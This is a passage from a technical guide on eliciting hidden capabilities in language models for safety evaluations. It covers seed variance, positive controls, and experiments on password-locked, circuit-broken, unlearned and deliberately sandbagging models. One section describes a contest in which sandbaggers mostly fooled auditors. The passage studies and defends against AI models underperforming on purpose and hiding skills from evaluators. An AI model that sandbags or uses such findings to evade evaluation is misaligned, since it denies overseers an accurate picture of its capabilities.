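The most direct positive control uses a model known to have the skill. Zloczower and colleagues trained the undefended version of each model in the same way as the defended version, and O'Brien and colleagues did the same with a model trained on unfiltered text. If the recipe fails on the comparison model too, its failure on the model of interest is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

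Success on the comparison model is less informative. If that model already displays the skill before training, a good score afterwards shows only that the recipe did no damage. The best learning rate also depends on the model's size and family, so a recipe tuned on one model may be too weak for another. An evaluator can't use this control to find out whether the model of interest hides its skill in a way the comparison model does not.

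An evaluator can avoid the first of these problems by hiding a skill on purpose. They take a copy of the model under test, password-lock a skill it is known to have, such as solving school mathematics problems, and check whether the recipe recovers it. This tests the learning rate, the number of steps and the template on nearly the same weights as the real run. It does not show that the recipe would recover a different skill, or one that the model hides for its own reasons. Such locks can be easy to undo, so the evaluator can make the control harder by allowing fewer demonstrations than the real run will have.

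The third kind of control uses an easier task in the same format. To test a model on planning difficult experiments, the evaluator might first train it to plan simple ones, with the same template, answer length and grader. If the model fails at the easier task, the software or settings are usually at fault. Even if it succeeds, the run may still have too little data or too few attempts that succeed by chance for the hard task, as the failed RL runs on the branching puzzle showed.

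O'Brien and colleagues used a related check to test whether their filtered models scored badly on multiple-choice biology questions only because they had seen fewer questions in that format. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents on other subjects. The filtered model's score on the biology test rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered model's rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. The gap stayed at almost 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause it.

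Even when a recipe passes all three controls, a failed run is evidence only about the methods in that recipe. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. If the users in question will have a search tool, the test needs to include one too.

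### When to stop

An evaluator with limited compute should plan the last comparison first, because it uses the most. Let $b$ be the compute needed for one full-length run. A search over five learning rates, each run for a fifth of the full length, takes $b$ in total. The control with a hidden skill takes another $b$, the main run $b$, and the doubled run $2b$, for a total of $5b$. An evaluator with 1,000 processor-hours should therefore plan a main run of at most 200, or less if they want to repeat runs with several seeds. If they spend all 1,000 hours on one long run, they cannot tell whether it was long enough.

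The doubled run can double the steps and the data together. If the score doesn't change, neither was limiting it much. If it does change, the search is unfinished, whichever was responsible. Short runs favour higher learning rates, so the main run should also be tried at the next lower rate if money allows.

The evaluator can reasonably stop, and use the result in an argument for an upper bound, when all of these conditions hold:

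1. The recipe recovered most of a skill that the evaluator had hidden in a copy of the model.
2. The best learning rate lies inside the range tried, with worse scores on both sides.
3. The best checkpoint comes before the end of the run, or the doubled run gained no more than $(U-B)/k$ points, after allowing for error in the measurement.
4. The model has kept its general ability, so that damage does not explain the low score.
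5. The remaining failures in the transcripts are real ones, with no refusals, formatting errors or cut-off answers among them.

The evaluator should fix $U$ and $k$ before the first run, because relaxing them becomes tempting when the budget is nearly spent. If the budget runs out with a condition unmet, the best score is only a lower bound, and the evaluator should report which condition failed. For example, if the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, whoever funds the next test will know to pay for a longer run.

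## How many random seeds to run, and which score to use

An evaluator who meets all five conditions but does only one run per setting can still miss a skill, because the same recipe may bring it out in one training run and not in the next. Qi and colleagues' tests of safeguards showed that changing the random seed can overturn a conclusion. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many times to repeat the training and which score to use in the bound.

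### What differs between two runs

In a LoRA run, the seed sets the starting values of one of the two small matrices and the order of the training examples. In RL it also influences which attempts the model makes, so two runs soon learn from different data. Runs with the same seed can still give different results, because graphics processors can do the same sums in a different order each time. *AQLoRA* (2026) trained a small model, phi-1.5, three times with one seed and six times with different seeds. The scores varied about as much with one seed (a standard deviation of 0.24 points) as with different seeds (0.25 points). "Seed variation" is therefore shorthand for everything that differs between training runs.

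Scores vary for two other reasons. A model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The test also contains only some of the questions it could have contained. If an evaluator trains $R$ models and each answers the same $N$ items $K$ times, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{RNK}.$$

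More answers per item reduce only the last term. The first term falls only with more training runs.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured the variation between training seeds almost by accident. While training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, they spent several weeks building five more sets of training data to improve its accuracy. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than any difference they had been trying to explain. All three models answered the same items and always chose the most likely token, so neither the choice of items nor random sampling of answers caused the gap. They estimated the usual margin of error for a test of that size at ±3.4 points.

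The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. If a model with that much variation between runs averages 75%, a score from one run on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Testing that run on 10,000 items would reduce the error only to 4.4 points, while training two more models and averaging all three scores on the original 1,000 items would reduce it to 2.9.

Variation between runs also affects the check in which the evaluator doubles the training budget and looks for a gain. With 400 test items, the difference between two scores had a standard error of about 3 points from the items alone. A standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs raises that to about 7, so comparing one ordinary run with one run at double the budget can detect only a very large gain.

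Repeated tests of one trained model do not count as separate runs. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a study of planning agents, evaluated each of ten seeds three times. It averaged the three results for each seed and calculated the uncertainty from the ten averages. Treating all thirty results as independent would have made the error bars too narrow.

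### Unstable fine-tuning, from BERT to current models

Researchers have studied this problem closely in BERT, an earlier language model fine-tuned mainly to classify text. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a 340-million-parameter BERT model 2,100 times across four tasks. Between runs, they changed only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer, which held 0.0006% of the parameters. These two changes contributed about equally to the spread in scores.

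One of the tasks was RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The best of 625 runs scored 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model, and more runs would probably have raised the best score further. Some of that gain may be luck, because the best run was chosen and scored on the same 277 items. Other runs failed, scoring about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

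In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) fine-tuned BERT on RTE with the standard recipe and 25 random seeds. The average accuracy was 50.9%, below the 53% from always giving the more common answer, but the best run reached 67.5%. An evaluator who saw only three of those runs would probably have concluded that BERT could not learn the task.

Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to the start of training, when the gradients almost vanished in the lower layers. They added a correction that lowers the learning rate in the first steps, and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. The average rose to 67.3% and the best run to 71.1%. Most of the failures here came from the training setup, and fixing it helped far more than rerunning it unchanged would have.

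They also tested the common belief that small datasets make fine-tuning unstable, which matters to evaluators with few demonstrations. When they cut three training sets to 1,000 examples and still trained for three epochs, many more runs failed. Training on the small sets for as many steps as on the full ones eliminated almost all of the extra failures, although the models were less accurate.

A rival method in the same comparison had a lower average on RTE (65.3%) and a much wider spread than the most stable recipe, but its best run reached 74.4%, 3 points above the stable recipe's best run. On 278 items, that difference could be chance. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should still keep both recipes, since the aim is to find the highest score that any permitted method can reach.

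Recent results for current models range from very stable to erratic across runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL on programming problems with three seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two RL runs differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where they differed by 4.0. But *Why2Speak* (2026) measured a behavioural effect instead of a capability, and got +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 from three RL runs with the same reward. The variation between these runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards it was comparing.

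After 6,000 training steps, the larger programming model solved about 62% of its test problems, so its runs had probably found plenty of correct attempts to reinforce. When evaluators look for a hidden skill, correct attempts may be so rare that some runs contain none. Repeated runs may then split into a few that improve rapidly and many that learn nothing.

LoRA can also add variation. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a model with 60 million parameters to write database queries and found a standard deviation of 6.3 points for LoRA at rank 2, compared with 0.8 for full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) ran 15 seeds of each method on a safety classification task. With learning rates fixed in advance, LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning on one model, and 10 of its 15 runs fell below full fine-tuning's worst. With learning rates chosen by a search, every LoRA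 run came within a point of full fine-tuning's median. A badly chosen learning rate may therefore explain much of what looks like bad luck with seeds.

Three runs are too few to measure how much scores vary from run to run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate from their three scores that the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. In *AQLoRA*, one method had 71 times the variance of another after three runs each, which made it look far less reproducible. A fourth run of each reduced that ratio to 1.9.

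An evaluator should also read the answers from an unusually low run. The Greek model that scored 68.7% failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. It probably lost some points because of formatting.

### Skills that only some pretraining runs acquire

Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, also has a seed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied pretraining seeds with Pythia, a family of open models that comes with ten independent pretraining runs at each size. They used five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and counted a skill as present if, at the end of training, the model's most likely next token was correct. One skill they tested was continuing a repeated sequence of numbers.

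Some of the small models never learned to do this, while others of the same size and with the same training did. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low for much of training, then jumped quickly, at a different time in each run. The jump coincided with a sudden change in the behaviour of the model's attention layers. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the skill.

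In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) had already found such splits in toy models. To imitate separate pretraining runs in a real language model, they replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights 80 times and trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to zero because it never learned the answer format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The experiment is mostly evidence that learning a format can depend on luck, and is weaker evidence about knowledge.

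An evaluator's claim is about one set of weights, produced by a pretraining run that has already happened. Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds shows how reliably a recipe works on those weights, but not what a pretraining run with a different seed would have produced. A bound on one model therefore does not carry over to a second model that the developer trains from scratch in the same way, and a skill in the second model does not prove that the first one has it.

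Pretraining variation matters more when a developer uses small models to predict what a large one will be able to do, because a small model may lack a skill only because of an unlucky pretraining run. Both studies found that larger models acquired a given skill more reliably. But neither study pretrained a model close in size to today's leading models, and harder skills might still depend on luck at that scale.

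### The chance of missing a skill

Suppose a fine-tuning run succeeds with probability $q$, where success means reaching a score that the evaluator chose in advance. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

After $n$ failures and no success, the evaluator can ask which success rates remain plausible. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

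$$q_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs | Chance that all fail if one run in five succeeds | 95% upper limit on the success rate if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 14 | 4% | 19% |
| 59 | Under 0.001% | 5% |

If a skill appears in one run in five, an evaluator who runs three seeds, a common number in the studies above, will miss it slightly more than half the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the evaluator needs 5 runs if half of runs succeed, 14 if one in five does, and 59 if one in twenty does.

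Even after 59 failed runs, someone who trains many times can still have a good chance of success. At a success rate of 5%, twenty runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. To bring that person's chance below 10%, an evaluator needs about 28 failures for every run the person will make, the same ratio as for repeated attempts at a task. Nobody is likely to pay for that many runs with a large model, so a count of failed seeds can only be one part of the argument.

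A positive control gives more information for the same money if the evaluator repeats it too. If the recipe recovers a deliberately hidden skill in ten runs out of ten, its success rate on that skill is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If the skill under test were as easy to recover, the chance that three runs would all fail would be less than 2%. The evaluator still has to argue that the two skills are comparable, but three failures are much stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill than they would be without the control.

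The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is easy to get wrong. The training software may ignore the seeds it receives, as happened in the tests of TAR. If an evaluator does SFT once and starts several RL runs from the same checkpoint, a fault in the SFT affects them all. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied only the seed of its last training stage and notes that the resulting spread does not measure variation across the full procedure. Dodge and colleagues found that some starting weights did better than others across different data orders, so each run should have both a new initialisation and a new data order.

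The limit also applies only to the recipe that the evaluator repeated. In the branching puzzle, where ordinary RL never found a correct path, running many more seeds would probably have produced more scores of zero. Adding easier puzzles solved the problem.

Varying the recipe along with the seed can therefore be better. Suppose half of all sensible recipes never work and the other half succeed in one run in five (the numbers are invented). An evaluator who runs one recipe twelve times has a 53% chance of seeing no success, because the recipe may never work. Running four recipes three times each reduces this to 33%, and running twelve recipes once each reduces it to 28%. However, the evaluator then learns less about how reliable any single recipe is.

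Stopping weak runs early saves money but can discard the run that would have scored highest. On one BERT task, Dodge and colleagues found that the best use of a budget for 20 full runs was to start 41 and continue only the 11 most promising after 30% of training. This worked because early scores predicted final ones. Early scores may predict very little in an RL run that has not yet found its first correct answer, or in a model that learns a skill as suddenly as the Pythia models did.

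### One good run in five

Suppose five runs of the same recipe score 22, 23, 24, 25 and 61. The best score is 61, and the mean is 31, which is not close to any of the scores. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, is 24. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used trimming to check whether a few bad runs explained LoRA's lower average. Trimming is sensible for that purpose, but here it would remove the only evidence that the model has the skill.

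An evaluator may also want to know what somebody would get by training a few times and keeping the best model. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this expected best score. Sort the $B$ observed scores from lowest to highest as $v_1,\dots,v_B$, and treat a future run as equally likely to produce any of them. If the scores are all different, the expected best of $n$ runs is

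$$\hat E_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

The first power in the brackets is the chance that all $n$ draws are $v_i$ or lower, and the second is the chance that they are all below $v_i$. The difference is the chance that $v_i$ is the best. For two draws from the invented scores,

$$\hat E_2=\frac{1\cdot22+3\cdot23+5\cdot24+7\cdot25+9\cdot61}{25}=37.4.$$

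For five draws the result is 49.1. This is below 61 because the same score can be drawn more than once under the formula, so five draws miss the 61 about a third of the time.

This estimate can never exceed the best observed score, because the brackets are never negative and add up to 1, which makes the estimate a weighted average of the observed scores. As $n$ grows, all the weight moves to the highest score and the curve flattens out at 61. If the evaluator had stopped after the first four runs, it would have flattened out at 25. The flat part of the curve therefore doesn't show the model's ceiling, and *Show Your Work* makes no claim about budgets larger than the one observed.

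The formula is also biased downward. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and give an unbiased version, which averages the best score over every possible set of $n$ different runs. For the invented scores, it gives 39.0 for two draws and 61 for five. It can't exceed the best observed score either. Tang and colleagues also tested a common method of computing confidence intervals for the original estimate by resampling the observed runs. With 50 runs, the 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 draws contained the true value only about 70% of the time. A low estimate with an overconfident interval is dangerous here because it can lead evaluators to set the upper bound on a model's ability too low.

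### When to use the best run and when to use the mean

The best run matters when someone can train a model repeatedly, test the results and keep the best one. Anyone with the weights can do this, as can a customer of a fine-tuning service who is willing to pay for each run. This is ordinary practice; Mosbach and colleagues note that BERT's developers restarted unstable training several times and kept the model that did best on development data. If an evaluator's five runs score between 22 and 61, an upper bound of 40 on what such people can achieve is wrong, because one run has already scored 61.

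The success rate still matters to them because it determines how many runs they need. If the rate is 20%, they need five runs on average. But one success in five runs gives only a rough estimate, since the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. An evaluator who has seen a single high score should run more seeds before describing the skill as rare or easy to bring out.

The mean score across seeds is the right figure for someone who will train once and has no way to tell a good model from a bad one. It is also right for comparing two recipes, since a recipe that gets more runs will tend to have a higher best score even if it is no better. If a developer has already fine-tuned a model and is about to release it, the evaluator should test those weights, because neither the mean nor the best score across seeds describes that model.

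The evaluator has to test the best-scoring model on fresh items before using its score, because choosing among runs favours lucky scores, just as choosing among prompts does. If a model gets 61 of 100 items right, luck cannot explain the score if its true accuracy is 24%, but its true accuracy could easily be 55%.

The evaluator should save the weights from the highest-scoring run and retest them on fresh items. Training again with the same recipe tests how often the recipe works, so a new run that scores 24% lowers that estimate but does not invalidate the first result. If the saved model scores 57% on the fresh items, the evaluator should use 57% as the estimate of $B$, and any ceiling has to be higher than that.

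## Comparing prompting and fine-tuning on the same models

Only experiments can show how often fine-tuning brings out at least as much of a model's ability as prompting does. These experiments require models that have a skill but don't display it, and they must test several fine-tuning methods and several prompting methods on every model.

### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They suppressed the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of dangerous biology with eight unlearning methods, which are forms of training meant to remove particular knowledge. They tested 65 models (eight checkpoints from each method plus one published model) on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on which guessing scores about 0.25.

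Five elicitation methods changed only the input. Four searched automatically for a string of text to add to the questions, and the fifth added a handwritten line presenting the questions as an answer key checked by experts. The same string had to work for every question, so it could not simply push the model towards a particular answer.

Six methods altered the model itself. Two changed its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. One removed the weights that seemed least important. The other three were short fine-tuning runs of at most 50 steps: LoRA on unrelated text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

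The table gives the WMDP-Bio scores of the original model and four of the suppressed ones. The last column gives each model's score before any elicitation on MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers.

| Model | No elicitation | Best input method | Best alteration | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
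| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting trains a model so that dangerous topics produce unusual activations. An evaluator with only the five input methods would have seen that model's score stay near chance and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but altering the model raised its score by 40 points. The agreement among the five input methods was weak evidence of a ceiling because they tended to fail on the same models, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between their success rates across the 65 models.

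TAR resisted both kinds of method, but it had lost most of its ability to write fluently, so its low score may reflect general damage. The original model is also an exception, because prompting raised its score more than alteration did. The best prompt added 5 points and the best alteration added 1, so an evaluator who treated the altered model's score as a ceiling would have set that ceiling 4 points too low.

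### How regular the advantage of fine-tuning was

For each suppressed model, Che and colleagues compared the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning with the best of the five input methods. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI also supplied a private input method, which most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that method on 60 of the 65 models.

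A smaller experiment measured compliance with harmful requests instead of biology knowledge. Fine-tuning beat the five input methods on eight of nine models, and the exception was a model that its makers had trained to comply with everything. Prompting therefore beat fine-tuning on two models with nothing suppressed, this one and the original Llama in the biology test. A likely reason is that short fine-tuning mostly removes suppression, so it adds little when nothing is suppressed.

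The result also depends on how good the prompts are. Che and colleagues tried Cascade, a commercial method from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation, on the nine models. Fine-tuning did not generally beat it.

The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they all descend from one base model and 64 of them come from eight training runs. If each run counted as one independent case, a result that held in all eight would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with exceptions in up to 31% of cases. The results also carried over poorly to a different test, as the amount an alteration raised a model's WMDP-Bio score only weakly predicted the model's performance on UK AISI's own biology evaluation.

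Che and colleagues reasonably describe fine-tuning as an empirically conservative estimate of what unseen prompts could achieve. But this pattern was observed in one family of models, and an evaluator who relies on it for another family is assuming that it holds there too.

### Where prompts were enough

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used an ordinary password lock to hide skills in some models. For others, they added circuit-breaking, which applies representation rerouting whenever the password is missing.

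Prompting recovered the hidden skill of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. Effective methods included worked examples and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's skill. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a prompt has to influence only one choice, but to write a working program the model must stay competent over hundreds of tokens. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

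Later results on the same kinds of model are less favourable to fine-tuning. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested prompting and fine-tuning on models from *The Elicitation Game* and on others instructed in their prompts to underperform. The fine-tuned scores below are averages of five runs.

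| Model | Better of prefilling and five examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base, password-locked | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Mistral instruct, password-locked | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Mistral base, circuit-broken | 60.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Mistral instruct, circuit-broken | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted to underperform, MMLU | 73.0% | 57.1% | 63.6% |
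| Mistral-24B, prompted to underperform, MMLU | 30.8% | 64.9% | 68.1% |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning on four of these six. The fine-tuning was probably too weak on the password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues took all their demonstrations from MMLU, although these models had been trained to hide answers about dangerous subjects. They also used few demonstrations, for example comparing four with sixteen, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock most of the performance on multiple-choice questions.

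The average fine-tuning score can also be well below the best run. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 89.5% with prefilling and averaged 77.0% with full fine-tuning, with a spread of 32.4 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, four runs at about 91% and one at about 19% would produce those figures. In that case, prefilling would score higher than the fine-tuning average but lower than the best fine-tuning run.

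### A contest between model builders and auditors

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested elicitation on models whose makers were trying to defeat it. One team built five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar did this on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The other three models did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages, to attract suspicion. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had made them.

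In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They mostly read transcripts and tested worked examples and sixteen system prompts (standing instructions given before the question). They correctly classified one of five models and wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. Cedar had gained less from the prompts than some honest models.

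When the auditors could train the models, they fine-tuned on a single correct transcript from a stronger model for each test. On every test, this raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password. The auditors ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking puzzles, but a later run raised its score there by about 35 points. The auditors had now classified two of the five correctly. They had trouble telling sandbaggers from honest models because honest models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on GPQA.

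Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, far less than the training did. Taylor and colleagues chose the epoch with the best result on the evaluation itself, which favours lucky scores, but with 78 puzzles luck would explain only a few points of the difference. The score with the password was therefore not an upper bound on what Oak could do. We can't tell from the size of the gain how much skill Oak had been hiding, because the training may have taught it something new.

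Training on one GPQA transcript raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but training on the other tests barely raised Oak's, because Oak underperformed only on the puzzles. This is the selective sandbagging that Clymer warned about, so an evaluator with no demonstrations of the dangerous task can't count on demonstrations of related tasks.

Training the models not to refuse also failed. Refusals fell almost to zero, but so did the sandbaggers' scores on most tests fall. The same approach had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, and Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be because earlier studies used refusal data much closer to the tests. Their result is another reason to doubt that prompting a helpful-only model is enough.

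They recommend training on the evaluation task itself, but they see a risk for reasoning models, which often develop a distinctive way of thinking through a problem. Training these models to imitate another model's transcripts might disrupt that way of thinking and lower their scores, even if the transcripts are correct. They did not test this. An evaluator can guard against this risk by using the model's own successful attempts as demonstrations, or by using RL where a reliable grader exists.

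### Changing activations instead of weights

An evaluator who has a model's weights can also change its activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Hofstätter and colleagues found this ineffective when they added a fixed change to the activations. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead set one component of the activations to the value it has when the model answers honestly.

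They ran the model on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and recorded the activations at each layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, scaled to length one. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $t^\star$ is the average honest position along $v$, the graft replaces $h$ with

$$h-(h^\top v)\,v+t^\star v.$$

The middle term removes the model's current position along $v$, and the last term puts the honest position in its place. This is done at five layers, which were chosen by a search.

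Le and colleagues tested the method on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. They measured the share of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores that each method closed:

$$R=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{locked score}}{\text{unlocked score}-\text{locked score}}.$$

On average, grafting closed 94–101% of the gap for each model, and fine-tuning closed 90–103%. A random change of the same kind closed almost none of it.

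In a small model that they examined closely, the score stayed low until the graft had moved the activations about 60% of the way to the honest value, then rose sharply, so a change half as large as the right one would have looked like a complete failure. On password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting closed 99% and 94% of the gap for two Mistral models but only 44% for a Gemma model. The earlier negative result therefore applied largely to one way of changing activations.

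The method needs access to the model's internals and some examples of honest behaviour. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming runs were enough, and they could come from a harmless task. A graft built on school science closed about 90% of the gap on questions about dangerous knowledge. But producing the honest runs required the password, which a real evaluator would not have. A version that didn't use the password closed only about 28% of the gap. When the honest examples came from a model that underperformed because of a prompt, the method closed about 0% of the gap in a model with a trained lock.

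In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) replaced the honest examples with correct answers. Their method calculates one change to the activations that makes the correct answers more likely on a few labelled questions, then applies that change to new questions. With 40 labelled questions, it raised the average score of six locked models from 0.05 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for LoRA and 0.92 for the honest models. It therefore needs about as much data as fine-tuning, and they tested it only on four-option questions.

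Niyigaba and colleagues measured which attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers, tended to vary together when the model answered honestly and when it underperformed. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links to their usual group. Combined with five worked examples, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score from 20% to 47%. A version that trained small adjustments to the selected heads reached 77%, slightly above LoRA's average of 74%, and its results varied much less between runs. This method also needs a contrast between honest and underperforming behaviour, though for the locked models they could create one without the password.

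Grafting and fine-tuning can both fail to recover a skill that a circuit-broken model still has. On one such model that Le and colleagues built, grafting slightly lowered the score and fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the gap. With the password, the same model scored within 4 points of the original, so it still had the skill. An evaluator without the password would have gotten similar scores from both methods, and both would have been far too low. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, later restored the full skill in models of this kind by replaying the stored internal traces of the password at every layer.

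The scoring method can hide such a failure. When Le and colleagues counted only the chosen letter, grafting seemed to close 89% of the gap on a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. But much of the grafted model's text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they required coherent answers.

### From hidden skills to natural failures

Unlearning is the most realistic of the methods that researchers used to make these models underperform, since a developer might apply it before releasing a model. The results of Che and colleagues should therefore apply best to cases where a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning is close to essential in those cases, because unlearning may have lowered the prompted score without removing the knowledge.

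Results on deliberate sandbagging are harder to extend to real sandbagging, because a password lock may be easier to undo. But Taylor and colleagues note that their models had learned directly when to underperform, while a real model might have to reason about it and so leave evidence in its chain of thought.

Le and colleagues used RL to train models to fail whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, a step towards more natural behaviour. When the answer was a single letter, grafting closed 95–101% of the gap in three model families. When the models wrote out their answers freely, grafting did not restore fluent performance in three of four training runs. Nobody knows whether sandbagging that arose without such training would resemble either version.

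Many real failures involve no concealment. The closest evidence on these comes from the honest models in these studies, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning was consistently better for them. The best prompt did more than fine-tuning for the original Llama, while fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised an honest model's score in the auditing game by 10 points. Better scaffolding produced a much larger gain for GPT-4 Turbo in the cybersecurity case. An evaluator should expect fine-tuning to have a large advantage when a skill has been suppressed, but has little reason to expect one otherwise.

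### Reading the two scores together

For anyone who can use both prompting and fine-tuning, the lower bound on what a model can do is the higher of the two methods' best held-out scores. The difference between these scores is meaningful only if it exceeds the measurement error, including the variation between training runs.

"Low" in the table means below the proposed ceiling $U$, and "high" means at or above it.

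| Pattern | How to read it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning clearly higher | The prompts missed something, or the training taught it. The prompted score is no ceiling for anyone who can train the model. | Use $B_F$ as a cautious estimate for people who can only prompt. Try the best prompts on the trained model. |
| Prompting clearly higher | The training was too weak, used unsuitable data or damaged the model. Its score supports no ceiling. | Use $B_P$ as the lower bound for everyone who can prompt. Repair the training before using it in an argument. |
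| Both low | This supports a ceiling if both searches were strong, but the same obstacle may have stopped both. | Run positive controls for each method, extend the budgets and read the failures. |
| Both high | The model can do the task, so the proposed ceiling is wrong. | Reject $U$. Combine the methods before proposing a higher ceiling, since agreement between them does not make their score the maximum. |

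The first two patterns can occur with both scores below $U$. When they do, the ceiling needs the same checks as when both scores are low. If prompting scores clearly higher than fine-tuning, an evaluator can't count the failed training as additional, independent evidence for the ceiling.

Two equal averages can also come from success on different questions. Suppose prompting and fine-tuning each solve 30% of a set of programming tasks, and 10% of the tasks are solved by both. Someone who can run the programs and keep whichever works would solve

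$$30\%+30\%-10\%=50\%.$$

Both averages would fall below a proposed ceiling of 40%, but that person could exceed it. The evaluator should therefore compare the results task by task and count this combination as a permitted method whenever the people covered by the claim could check the answers.

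## Telling whether training revealed a skill or taught it

If a fine-tuned model scores clearly higher than the same model with its best prompt, either the model already had the skill and the prompts failed to elicit it, or the training taught it. If the training taught it, the fine-tuned score overstates what people who can only prompt the model could get from it.

Evaluators should require stronger evidence that training taught a skill than that it revealed one, because mistaking a revealed skill for a taught one is the worse error. It leads them to dismiss what may be the only evidence that a better prompt would work. If they make the opposite error, they overestimate what prompting can achieve, which may delay a harmless release.

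### Why a rising accuracy curve is not enough

Suppose two models each score 25% on four-option questions, which is what guessing would give. One has knowledge of the subject but doesn't use it, and the other has none. After fine-tuning, both score 70%. The two models' scores match both before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show which model already had the knowledge.

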